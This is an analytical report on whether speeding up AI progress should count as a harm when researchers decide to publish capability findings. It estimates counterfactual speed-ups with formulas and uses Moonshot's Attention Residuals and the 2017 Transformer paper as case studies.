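# Does speeding up AI progress count as a harm when deciding whether to publish a finding?

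## What it means to call faster AI progress a harm of publication

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers commonly post their papers publicly, sometimes with code, and others build on them. Some of these papers could help criminals, and much of the writing on responsible publication deals with that danger. A finding that would help no criminal might still bring more powerful AI sooner, and people who work on AI governance disagree about whether a publisher should count this speedup as a harm.

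Suppose a researcher has written a paper on a training method that cuts compute by a fifth, and she must decide whether to publish it. Compute is the processing that chips do to train a model, and it is the main input of the business. A fraudster or a poisoner could do nothing with the method, since neither trains large models. But every frontier developer, a company or laboratory that trains the most capable models of its time, could use it in the next training run.

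Something close to this happened in 2026. In the standard design of a language model, each of its many layers adds its output to a running total with equal weight, so any single layer's share of the total shrinks as more layers are added. In March, *Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026), a paper by the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot, introduced a design that replaces the running total with a weighted selection, so each layer can draw on the earlier outputs most useful to it. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a model using one form of the technique matched a standard model with 20 percent less training compute, and Moonshot later used that form in its large model Kimi K3.

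Other groups picked up the method within weeks. In May, the researchers behind *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) rebuilt it from the description in Moonshot's paper because, they wrote, the original implementation was not public. They ran their experiments on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Improved variants followed in July and October. By November, eight months after the first paper, the developers of an 80-billion-parameter model reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that they had adopted the form Moonshot uses. In their trials on smaller models, it had lowered the training error and raised the score on a set of English-language mathematics problems by 4.9 points. Nobody involved broke a rule or meant any harm, and on the ordinary view of science this is a success.

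### Information hazards, misuse and acceleration

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He classified these hazards by the form in which the information travels and by their effect. The forms include specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen; a bare idea, such as the thought that fission could drive a bomb; and attention, which a publication can draw to something already public. Among the effects, two bear on AI progress. An enemy hazard arises when a foe grows stronger by learning something. A development hazard arises when progress in a field creates new capabilities that turn out to have bad consequences, regardless of who the competitors are. Bostrom's example of a development hazard is the physics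 that preceded the atomic bomb. He catalogued harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

A misuse hazard is the possibility that a particular bad actor uses a published finding to do damage, and it is similar to Bostrom's enemy hazard. An acceleration hazard is the possibility that publishing a finding does harm by speeding up AI progress, no matter who uses it, which is closer to his development hazard. To reduce misuse, one can ask what the bad actor lacks and withhold that piece until defenders are ready. With acceleration, the people who act on the paper are competent engineers at lawful companies, and the harm, if there is any, comes from the world reaching a dangerous level of capability sooner and with less preparation. Screening readers, a common remedy for misuse, does little good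 here because the developers who could speed up would pass any ordinary screening. People also disagree about whether the early arrival of powerful AI is bad, whereas everyone agrees that a poisoning is.

The public argument over whether to publish AI research began with misuse. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) set out the disagreements among AI researchers soon after OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious applications, and it discussed prudence in terms of malicious users. Four years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing leads to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms and a quicker arrival of advanced AI.

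OpenAI was considering a product launch rather than a paper. It asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changes to the launch would alter the risk of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would both reduce the risk. OpenAI called its approach experimental, and its definition combines faster progress with tighter races, though progress can speed up without races getting tighter. For example, a finding might move every developer forward by three months and leave the gaps between them unchanged. This report therefore uses "acceleration hazard" to refer to speed, and treats races as one way that speed might do harm.

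### What counts as a capability finding, and how it spreads

A capability finding is a result that helps make AI systems more capable. Examples include better architectures, better training methods, and scaling rules, which predict how much a model improves as its developer adds data and compute. A finding that saves compute counts as much as one that improves a model directly, because a developer that needs a fifth less compute for a given model can use the same budget to build a stronger one.

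Researchers can state the size of such a finding as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an ordinary model's training compute would have to grow for it to match the new model. A saving of one fifth is a gain of 1/0.8, or 1.25. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), which presents a variant of Moonshot's method, reports this measure. To calculate it, researchers train models at several sizes and fit a curve of roughly the form L = A·C^(−β) + E, where L is the model's error, C is the compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and β come from the fit. They then use the curve to find how much more compute the old method needs to reach the new method's error. The curve is flat at large scale, so a small drop in error is equivalent to a large increase in compute. In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), Moonshot's method lowered the error by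 only 1.8 percent at the largest size tested, yet its average gain over four sizes was 1.35, and the new variant reached 1.58.

These numbers deserve some suspicion. People who propose a variant usually want it to do well, and the July paper's gains of 1.3 to 1.8 come from models with a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than frontier models. Still, the numbers show what kind of unpublished finding the researcher in the dilemma has, and that others may soon improve on it.

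A finding can speed up AI progress even if it isn't labeled as capabilities research. A technique meant to make models safer sometimes also makes them more useful, and a report that an expensive idea failed saves other laboratories the expense of trying it. The publisher also usually cannot choose which uses to speed up. Bostrom (2016) pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that basic AI research looks for general solutions to learning problems, so its results will serve a very wide range of applications.

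Papers are one of several ways findings spread. The Moonshot case shows that a paper alone can be enough for a capable team, and published code shortens the work. Rivals can also take products apart, and they learn from a working product that what it does is possible. OpenAI's own study of GPT-4 concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by raising demand for competitors' products there, which would speed up progress without disclosing any method. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns as an important channel, and firms deliberately hire each other's employees. Findings also spread through leaks and theft.

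A researcher who withholds her paper closes only one of these routes. She therefore needs to consider the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier a level of capability arrives if she publishes than if she withholds the finding. If another group is two months from the same result, withholding hers can delay the capability by about two months at most.

### The premise that withholding needs

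Bostrom's 2016 paper divided the near-term question of openness into whether openness speeds up AI development and whether faster development is desirable. The answer to the second question is easy to assume, but withholding a capability finding to avoid speeding up AI progress makes sense only if faster progress is bad on balance.

A little notation makes the point plain. Let Δt be the counterfactual speed-up in months, let v be the value to the world of each month by which powerful AI comes earlier (negative if earlier is worse), and let c be what science and the public would lose if the finding stayed secret. Withholding is right only when

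Δt × v + c < 0.

Since Δt and c are not below zero, the sum can be negative only if v is. The sign of v is the sign of acceleration. A researcher who misjudges Δt will be somewhat too cautious or somewhat too bold. One who wrongly takes v to be negative does damage by being cautious, and the larger her finding, the more damage she does. The formula is crude because it treats every month alike and leaves out the possibility that a month matters more for one developer than for another. Much of the dispute is about such omissions.

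Several camps have views on whether faster AI progress is harmful, and many people belong to more than one. Alignment pessimists think it is harmful because alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, needs more time than capability research is leaving it. Accelerationists, including the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, think it is beneficial because they believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks and every delay postpones them. Advocates of defensive acceleration (d/acc), a position from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, care less about overall speed than about whether protective technologies get ahead of dangerous ones. Others focus on how rivals push one another to move faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing developers pass through each level of capability with less safety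 research done than they would have had without a race.

Others hold that nobody knows whether faster AI progress does more harm than good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an 18-month sprint in which a laboratory puts half its compute into capability research and a twentieth into safety. Whether delay lowers the risk in that sprint depends on which of two effects is larger. Defenders of open science distrust the practice of counting faster progress as a harm in publication decisions. One concern in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is that an exception for hazardous information becomes a cover for "selective opacity" if there is no procedure for deciding who may invoke it.

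### The order of the questions

The dilemma breaks into questions that are best answered in a fixed order, because the answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. How much would this publication speed things up? Bostrom expected marginal increases in openness to have no more than a modest influence on the pace of AI. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, who favour more restraint, also thought the effect on the arrival of very advanced AI was probably small. Where the speed-up is close to nothing, the researcher can publish without settling anything else.

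2. Is faster worse or better? This is the sign, and it depends on how quickly alignment can catch up, on what early AI would be worth, and on whose interests one counts. Bostrom noted that almost 1 percent of the human population dies each year, so that somebody who cares mainly about people now alive has a strong reason to want the benefits early.

3. What gets faster, and who? The same method might help a team that builds defences against cyberattacks as well as a reckless competitor, or it might do nothing except narrow a leader's margin.

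4. What does withholding cost? Other scientists lose the chance to find mistakes and to build on the work, and Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restriction can concentrate control over AI in a few rich groups. The cost also depends on the form that withholding takes, because a researcher can choose what to release, when, and to whom. At the strict end, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a proposal to make high-risk organisations submit their results to a verification authority before they publish.

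5. Which rule should she use if the answers stay uncertain? Wasil and colleagues observe that a secret finding can still come out later while a published one cannot be taken back. That is a reason to wait, though it would be a reason to wait about almost everything.

For most of the field's history, asking whether faster AI progress is a harm would have seemed odd inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on frontier developers, including his own company, to improve their models more slowly. If he is right, a researcher with a method that makes everyone's next training run a fifth cheaper can no longer assume that publishing it benefits the world, because the method works against the slowdown he proposes.

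## Estimating how much a publication would speed progress up

Nobody can observe how much a paper speeds up progress, because that would require seeing the same year both with and without the paper. The researcher whose method cuts compute by a fifth can still estimate the speed-up in four steps.

1. Convert the finding into time, by asking how long the field would need at its usual pace to make the same gain in other ways.
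2. Multiply by the chance that no leading developer already has an equivalent method.
3. Multiply by the chance that nobody rediscovers or leaks the method before the date that matters, meaning the date on which AI reaches the level of capability she is worried about.
4. Add whatever time the publication saves by drawing investment and attention to AI.

As a formula, in days:

Δt = 365 × (ln g / ln G) × p × q + s

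Here g is the finding's compute-equivalent gain (1.25 for her method), p is the chance that no leader has it, q is the chance that it stays undiscovered until the date that matters, and s is the effect of investment and attention. G is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data.

As an illustration, suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A one-off 1.25-fold gain is then worth ln 1.25 / ln 15 of a year, or about 30 days, and a 2-fold gain is worth about 93 days. Suppose the researcher also thinks there is a 40 percent chance that no leading developer has her method and, if so, a one in three chance that nobody else finds it in time. On these estimates, the 1.25-fold gain has a 2 in 15 chance of speeding progress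 up by about 30 days and a 13 in 15 chance of not speeding it up at all, for an expected speedup of 4 days.

### What a gain is worth in days

The logarithms come from steady exponential growth. Effective compute grows by a factor of G^t in t years, so a finding that multiplies it by g at once is equivalent to t years of growth, where G^t = g. Solving for t gives ln g / ln G.

The growth of training compute is the better measured of G's two parts. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6.

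Estimates for algorithms vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates between 3-fold and 4-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F, by C = k log F + b. They estimated k from families of Llama models that share a training recipe, then measured how fast b, the quality of the algorithms, rose at the frontier. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. However, the estimate ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold depending on the Llama family.

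Anson Ho, the first of those researchers, gave a higher estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess was 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he said it might change from day to day. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, these rates give the following values.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Growth in effective compute | Value of a 1.25x finding | Value of a 2x finding |
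|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 35 days | 110 days |
| 3x | 15x | 30 days | 93 days |
| 6x | 30x | 24 days | 74 days |
| 10x | 50x | 21 days | 65 days |
| 50x | 250x | 15 days | 46 days |

She can leave the 25-fold disagreement about algorithms to specialists, because it changes the value of her finding by a little more than a factor of 2. The value depends on the rate only through its logarithm.

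Her own figure for g deserves more suspicion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small language model one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total saving of 21.7 times, but the innovations together saved only 7.9 times. On a log scale, that is about two thirds of the predicted gain. If her method overlaps as much with what frontier developers already use, her 30 days become about 20.

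A finding can also help much more at the frontier than in the test that revealed it. In the same experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over its predecessor at a tiny training budget and a 26-fold advantage at a budget 30 times larger. But Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. If she has only tested her method on small models, she doesn't know whether its advantage will grow or shrink at larger scale.

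### Whether a leader already has it

Frontier developers keep most of their training methods secret, so p is a guess about what other developers are doing internally. The gaps between their models provide some indirect evidence. Ho, Denain and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier was advancing 0.55 units a year, which puts several companies within a few months of one another. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with publicly downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

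Companies that close together are probably working on similar problems, and a method that follows naturally from the published literature has probably occurred to one of them. The literature may also be a poor guide to what they know. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most recent software progress, and companies spend billions on data but publish few papers about it.

The 40 percent in the illustration would be too high for a straightforward improvement to a component that dozens of groups are already adjusting, and too low for an idea from a neglected corner of the field. If a leader already has the method, publishing it leaves the frontier where it was but still helps everyone behind that leader catch up. This matters more for races between developers than for the arrival date.

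### Rediscovery, and why a head start fades

Suppose she publishes in January, and another group would otherwise have published the same method in September. From January to September, developers have a quarter more effective compute than they would have had, and a capability that arrives in those months can arrive up to 30 days early. From September on, the method is public either way, so effective compute is g × G^t in both cases and a capability due the following year arrives on the same day. q multiplies the whole gain because the paper produces only a temporary lead if another group rediscovers the method before the date that matters.

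This account is slightly oversimplified. Other people build on findings, as they did on Moonshot's, and a head start on a method is also a head start on its variants. Some of the lead can therefore remain after others rediscover the method, up to the eight months between January and September.

If rediscovery is equally likely in every month and takes m months on average, the chance q that a method stays undiscovered until the date, T months away, is e^(−T/m). When rediscovery takes a year on average, q is one in three if the date is about 13 months away. At six months q rises to 0.61 and her finding is worth 7 days, while at two years q falls to 0.14 and the finding is worth less than 2 days. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a reason to worry more about each publication, even when they agree with others about the finding's size.

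### How long o1's method stayed secret

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a real case to compare with these guesses. OpenAI announced its first one, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the method. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the older GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10 times as much compute in pre-training, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text, to match o1 on three benchmarks of science and mathematics. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a gain of that size equals about ten months of progress.

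The Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1 came out. So q for one of the largest gains of recent years was zero, or close to it, for any relevant date after that month.

How far DeepSeek got there alone is harder to say. It at least knew that the approach worked, because OpenAI had announced it. DeepSeek may also have used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ho finds it less mysterious that R1 came close to o1 so quickly when software improves several-fold a year, "especially if there was a lot of distillation involved". *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes R1 as the work of a laboratory that changed direction extremely quickly and beat many American companies to a reasoning model. Neither source establishes how much, if at all, R1 benefited from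 o1's answers.

The difference matters to a researcher with an unpublished paper. If DeepSeek needed only its own engineers, other groups may be about to find her method too. If it needed the announcement, she can expect her method to stay secret for longer than four months if she says nothing. Distillation matters least to her, because it requires a product that others can query. It is a serious way to copy companies that do have products. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract what makes it work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete by distilling and by attracting talent. For a researcher who stays quiet, four months is probably near the short end of how long a method stays secret.

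Some methods have taken much longer to spread. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from an AI safety company, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its steps. A small circle around the text-adventure game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became common knowledge. Laboratories then began training models to do it. Conjecture concludes that this gap slowed progress drastically. But the method may have spread slowly because earlier models were too weak to gain much from it, in which case the circle's silence delayed progress very little.

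### Investment and attention

Money that a publication attracts stays in the field after somebody else finds the method, so s is added at the end instead of being multiplied by p and q. The best-known attempt to estimate this effect concerns a product, ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the discussion of his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a critic credited ChatGPT's success mostly to RLHF and argued that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

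Christiano thought this absurd until the critic explained that the total in question was $200 to $500 billion a year. He then estimated that an increase of 2 to 5 percent might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that this money would aim more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending does, and that there was some chance the release had transformed the race between Microsoft and Google.

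According to *Trends in AI*, the computing capacity that AI companies added each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. But Nvidia's much better H100 chip arrived in the same period, and nobody knows how much companies would have spent in 2023 if ChatGPT had come out a year later.

It is reasonable to set s to zero for a paper on saving compute, which would have far less effect than ChatGPT did, but a paper showing that an expensive new approach is worth the expense is a different case. In an Effective Altruism Forum post on acceleration, Hobbhahn and Räuker report that EleutherAI, which wanted to release an open model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, thought more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 came the moment OpenAI published the paper. EleutherAI had a motive to believe this, since it made the group's own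 release look harmless. The figure is rhetoric, but the same mechanism, showing that something can be done, may have helped DeepSeek.

### "It will happen anyway"

Researchers who publish capability findings often say that someone else would soon have done the same. Christiano wrote of RLHF that it was increasingly "overdetermined that people would have done it". In the formula, this means that q is close to zero, a claim that needs evidence for each finding. His critic offered evidence against it, pointing out that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, whose staff came in substantial part from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the people who built ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without him.

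One of Conjecture's reasons for rejecting the argument was that few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so an idea that looked obvious could sit unused for years. That was a fair description of the field then, but it fits much less well now that several companies are within months of each other and many others are watching what they release.

Its better-known reply is that small early gains compound. The essay argues that progress looks exponential for a while, so raising the curve slightly early on has large consequences later, including a significantly earlier date for the first lethal system. The absolute gain does grow: if effective compute is a quarter higher from today, the difference is 15 times as large in a year. But the publisher cares about dates, and the higher curve reaches any given level 30 days sooner, both now and in a decade.

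This holds for any growth, exponential or not, whose pace depends only on how far the field has already come. A jump forward then saves exactly the time the field would have needed to cover the same ground, and nothing that happens afterwards can add to that saving. For an early gain to bring dangerous AI forward by two years, it would have to be worth two years of everybody's work on the day it came out. Compounding does matter when a finding changes the pace itself, as extra investment may, but a one-off saving of compute doesn't change the pace.

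Conjecture also objected, correctly, that these small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. Ten papers that each speed progress up by 4 days would together speed it up by 40 days, or somewhat less because the gains overlap. Withholding by others also changes q, since a method takes longer to reappear when many people keep quiet. The 4-day estimate applies to a lone researcher in a field that publishes freely. A company or conference that sets a rule for hundreds of papers should estimate the effect of the whole rule.

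### When AI systems look for the methods

All of these numbers are based on people doing the searching, which is starting to change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 analysis of the code behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In that analysis, the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in a year. Writing code is a large part of testing better training methods, though only part of finding them.

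Automated search would lower every factor in the estimate for an ordinary finding. A leading developer whose agents try thousands of variations a week would learn little from one more in a paper. Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows 100-fold a year, that the chance of no leader having her method falls to 20 percent, that rediscovery takes three months on average, and that the date that matters is six months away. A 1.25-fold gain would then speed progress up by 18 days before the discounts and about half a day after them.

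Ho argues that a shortage of compute for large training runs may hold automated research back, because many of the biggest gains appear only at scale. If he is right, ideas will become easy to generate but large experiments will stay expensive, and a paper that reports the results of a very large run will give readers something their AI agents can't work out by reasoning alone.

The other kind is a finding that makes AI systems better at research. It raises G, which the formula treats as fixed, and its effect does compound. A method that makes all progress 5 percent faster brings a date two years away forward by about 35 days, and a date four years away by about 70. How much room there is for such findings depends on what economists call the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency of training, each round of improvement makes the next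 one faster. Ho reports that estimates of the returns fall on both sides of that threshold. He leans against a runaway process because compute is scarce, but gives something like a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell describes a different limit, which is that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up their work and put it back together.

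## Test case: the Transformer paper of 2017

The compute-saving method in the dilemma is modest, so the four-day estimate for it may be a poor guide to findings that changed the field. The most famous of those is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly every large language model since 2018. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which presented it as a better way to translate between languages.

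### What the paper contributed

Many of the best translation systems of the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary from each word to the next. The standard kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). A recurrent network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, which wastes much of a modern chip's capacity. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, explained in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that a chip that applies a model's weights to a single item spends 99 percent of its time fetching those weights from memory. Fetching them is only worthwhile if the chip handles many items at once.

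The Transformer drops the running summary and relates every word directly to every other word. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query with the keys of all the words to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

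where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. This is all matrix multiplication, so a chip can work on the whole sentence at the same time, and two distant words are one step apart instead of dozens. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text.

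Vaswani and colleagues trained the network on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

| System | Type of network | BLEU, English to German | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (2016) | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Mixture of experts (2017) | Recurrent, using only some of its parts for each word | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
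| ConvS2S (2017) | Convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base | Attention only | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Attention only | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. It beat every earlier system at translating English to German, including combinations of several models, with about a third of the compute of the earlier system in the table that used the least. The big model trained for 3.5 days and scored 41.8 on English to French, against 40.56 for the best earlier single model. The compute figures are rough because the researchers multiplied training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip. They also got good results on a task besides translation, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and they released their code.

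### Who used it, and when

Other groups began copying the design before the paper was presented at NIPS 2017, the main machine learning conference. One of the conference's anonymous reviewers called the work "already the talk of the community" and said many people were trying to replicate it. The reviewer had also spent a lot of time reimplementing it. By May 2018, *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) had trained and modified Transformers on a single gaming graphics card, using open-source code.

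The Transformer soon spread beyond translation. OpenAI trained one to predict the next word of ordinary text and released it as GPT in June 2018, a year after the paper. Google's BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words, followed in October. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry test suite for comparing training hardware, uses the Transformer for translation and keeps the less accurate GNMT as its only recurrent network. GPT-2, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were also Transformers. According to NVIDIA, which sells the chips used to train them, other papers had cited the original more than 100,000 times by 2024.

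This record establishes that everybody used the paper. It doesn't establish how long they would have taken to find something as good.

### How long the field would have needed without it

Most of the techniques in "Attention Is All You Need" were already public. In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio gave a recurrent translation network an attention mechanism, which let it look back at particular words of the source sentence. In 2016, Parikh and colleagues used attention without recurrence, one of the few such cases Vaswani and colleagues knew of. Vaswani and colleagues claimed only that, as far as they knew, theirs was the first system to turn one sequence into another by relying entirely on attention. The NIPS reviewer who reimplemented the work wrote that none of the techniques were "strikingly novel in themselves".

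Rivals were also trying to remove the word-by-word bottleneck. The Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S all used convolutions, which process windows of neighbouring words in parallel. ConvS2S, from Facebook, came out a month before the Transformer. These networks needed more operations to connect words that were further apart, but they trained in parallel, so the advantage of parallel training would have arrived anyway. The rivals were not entirely independent, though, because Łukasz Kaiser helped write both the Extended Neural GPU paper and the Transformer paper. A Google policy of withholding would probably have covered both.

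Shazeer told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that the idea felt "in the air", but that some group still had to do it. The reviewer's experience suggests that doing it was hard. Many of the settings appeared only in the code, and the schedule for adjusting the size of each training step mattered a great deal. A simple training method that worked for LSTMs seemed to fail for the Transformer. Another group could have had the same idea in 2017, trained the model badly and given up.

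How much the field would have lost in the meantime depends on how much better Transformers are than recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues found that this advantage grows with scale, and they measured how fast. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same text, tuning each kind separately. The part of the error that compute can remove fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The factor by which an LSTM needs more compute to match a Transformer therefore grows with the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28 (one minus 0.067/0.093), so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase. At the compute levels of 2017, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. Extrapolating to 2023 gives about 352 times for an early Transformer.

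These extrapolations run far beyond the experiments. When the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of all algorithmic gains up to 2023, originally 3,360-fold, ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their LSTM was also a plain, single-layer one. People have spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so they would have got better at scaling LSTMs if the field had stayed with them.

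A statistical comparison gives a much smaller gain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to 103 Transformers and 127 other published language models. They estimated that using the Transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times the compute, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This estimate is closer to the counterfactual because it compares the Transformer with what researchers were actually building at the time. It may still be too low because, as they point out, the Transformer also made it convenient for companies to use far more compute.

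The formula from the previous section converts these gains into time. Over this period, training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improved about 2.8-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 11.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gain equals about 10 months of progress and a 77-fold gain about 21 months. But the 2.8-fold figure includes the Transformer's own contribution, so progress without it would have been slower. If algorithms had not improved at all and progress had come only from buying more chips, the same gains would equal 17 months and just over three years.

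A three-year delay assumes that nobody else would have built an attention-only network, or anything as good, before 2020. That is hard to believe, because the field already had all the parts and a strong commercial reason to combine them, and a convolutional model came close in the same season. The delay couldn't have lasted much longer than another group would have needed to find the design and make it work. Six months to a year and a half seems reasonable, though any estimate is largely a guess.

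Even a one-year speed-up would be about ninety times the one estimated for the method in the dilemma. More of it probably lasted, because GPT and BERT were built on the Transformer, and later work was built on them. But chips kept improving and budgets kept growing regardless of what Google published. If the Transformer had appeared in 2018 or 2019, there would have been more unused computing capacity (an overhang), and developers could have scaled it up faster.

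Withholding the paper also wouldn't have stopped Google from using the Transformer, and departing staff could still have spread it. Footnotes to the paper indicate that two of its eight authors had left the company by the time it was published.

### The benefits that came early

The paper was meant to improve machine translation, and it did so at once. Shazeer named search and accessibility as other uses at Google. The largest scientific benefit came in predicting protein structure, a field the paper never mentions. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a network built around attention, predicted the shapes of many proteins with an accuracy close to laboratory measurement.

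The discount for rediscovery also applies to these benefits. If somebody else would have found the design a year later, publishing the paper brought about a year of better translation, and perhaps a year of better protein predictions, but not everything that Transformers have done since. People who cite AlphaFold in favour of publication and people who cite ChatGPT against it both tend to ignore this discount. The benefits and the risks came from the same few equations, so nobody in 2017 could have released one without the other.

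### What anyone could have known in 2017

Informed readers quickly saw that the paper mattered, but they expected it to affect a narrower field than it did. One enthusiastic NIPS reviewer predicted a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly". Another recommended the new architecture because it trained faster and improved on earlier work by about one BLEU point, and asked for tests of statistical significance. The third hoped for a more in-depth version. None of them mentioned risk, but this proves little, because reviewers judge papers and don't forecast their effect on the world. Vaswani and colleagues looked beyond language and planned to extend the design to images, audio and video, but this too was ordinary research.

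Google's own leaders underestimated what they had built. Shazeer told The Batch that he had been surprised by how well Transformers carry what they learn from one task to another, the property GPT and BERT depend on. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Patel that the company had an internal chatbot before ChatGPT came out but didn't quite appreciate how useful such systems could be for things people wouldn't ask a search engine. When Patel asked whether Google would still have published the Transformer, Shazeer answered that Google probably needed to see how big the opportunity was, often from what other companies were doing with it. According to Radical Blog, Geoffrey Hinton asked Dean whether Google regretted publishing the paper, and Dean said no. Both questions were about Google's interests, so neither answer shows whether publication benefited the world.

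Somebody in 2017 might still have reasoned that good language models lead to general AI, and that making them much cheaper to train is dangerous. Shazeer told Patel that predicting the next word had struck him early on as the best problem in the world, because a system that did it very well could do pretty much anything. But it was hard to tell which paper would matter, because a small test doesn't show whether a finding's advantage will grow with scale.

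A simple rule for withholding findings can catch minor ones and miss important ones. Suppose that every laboratory in 2017 had withheld any translation method that beat GNMT with less than half of GNMT's training compute. The rule would have caught the Transformer, whose base model needed a seventh. It would also have caught ConvS2S, which needed about 40 percent, though the Transformer made it obsolete within months. It would have missed the mixture of experts, which needed 87 percent. Large language models now use that technique widely, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it makes training up to twice as efficient.

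A broader rule covering every capability finding would have caught all three papers. It would also have caught other papers Vaswani and colleagues cite from that year, including tricks for training LSTMs faster, a large comparison of translation designs, and a method for summarising documents. Across the whole field, the rule would have held back a large share of the year's research to stop one paper that nobody could identify in advance.

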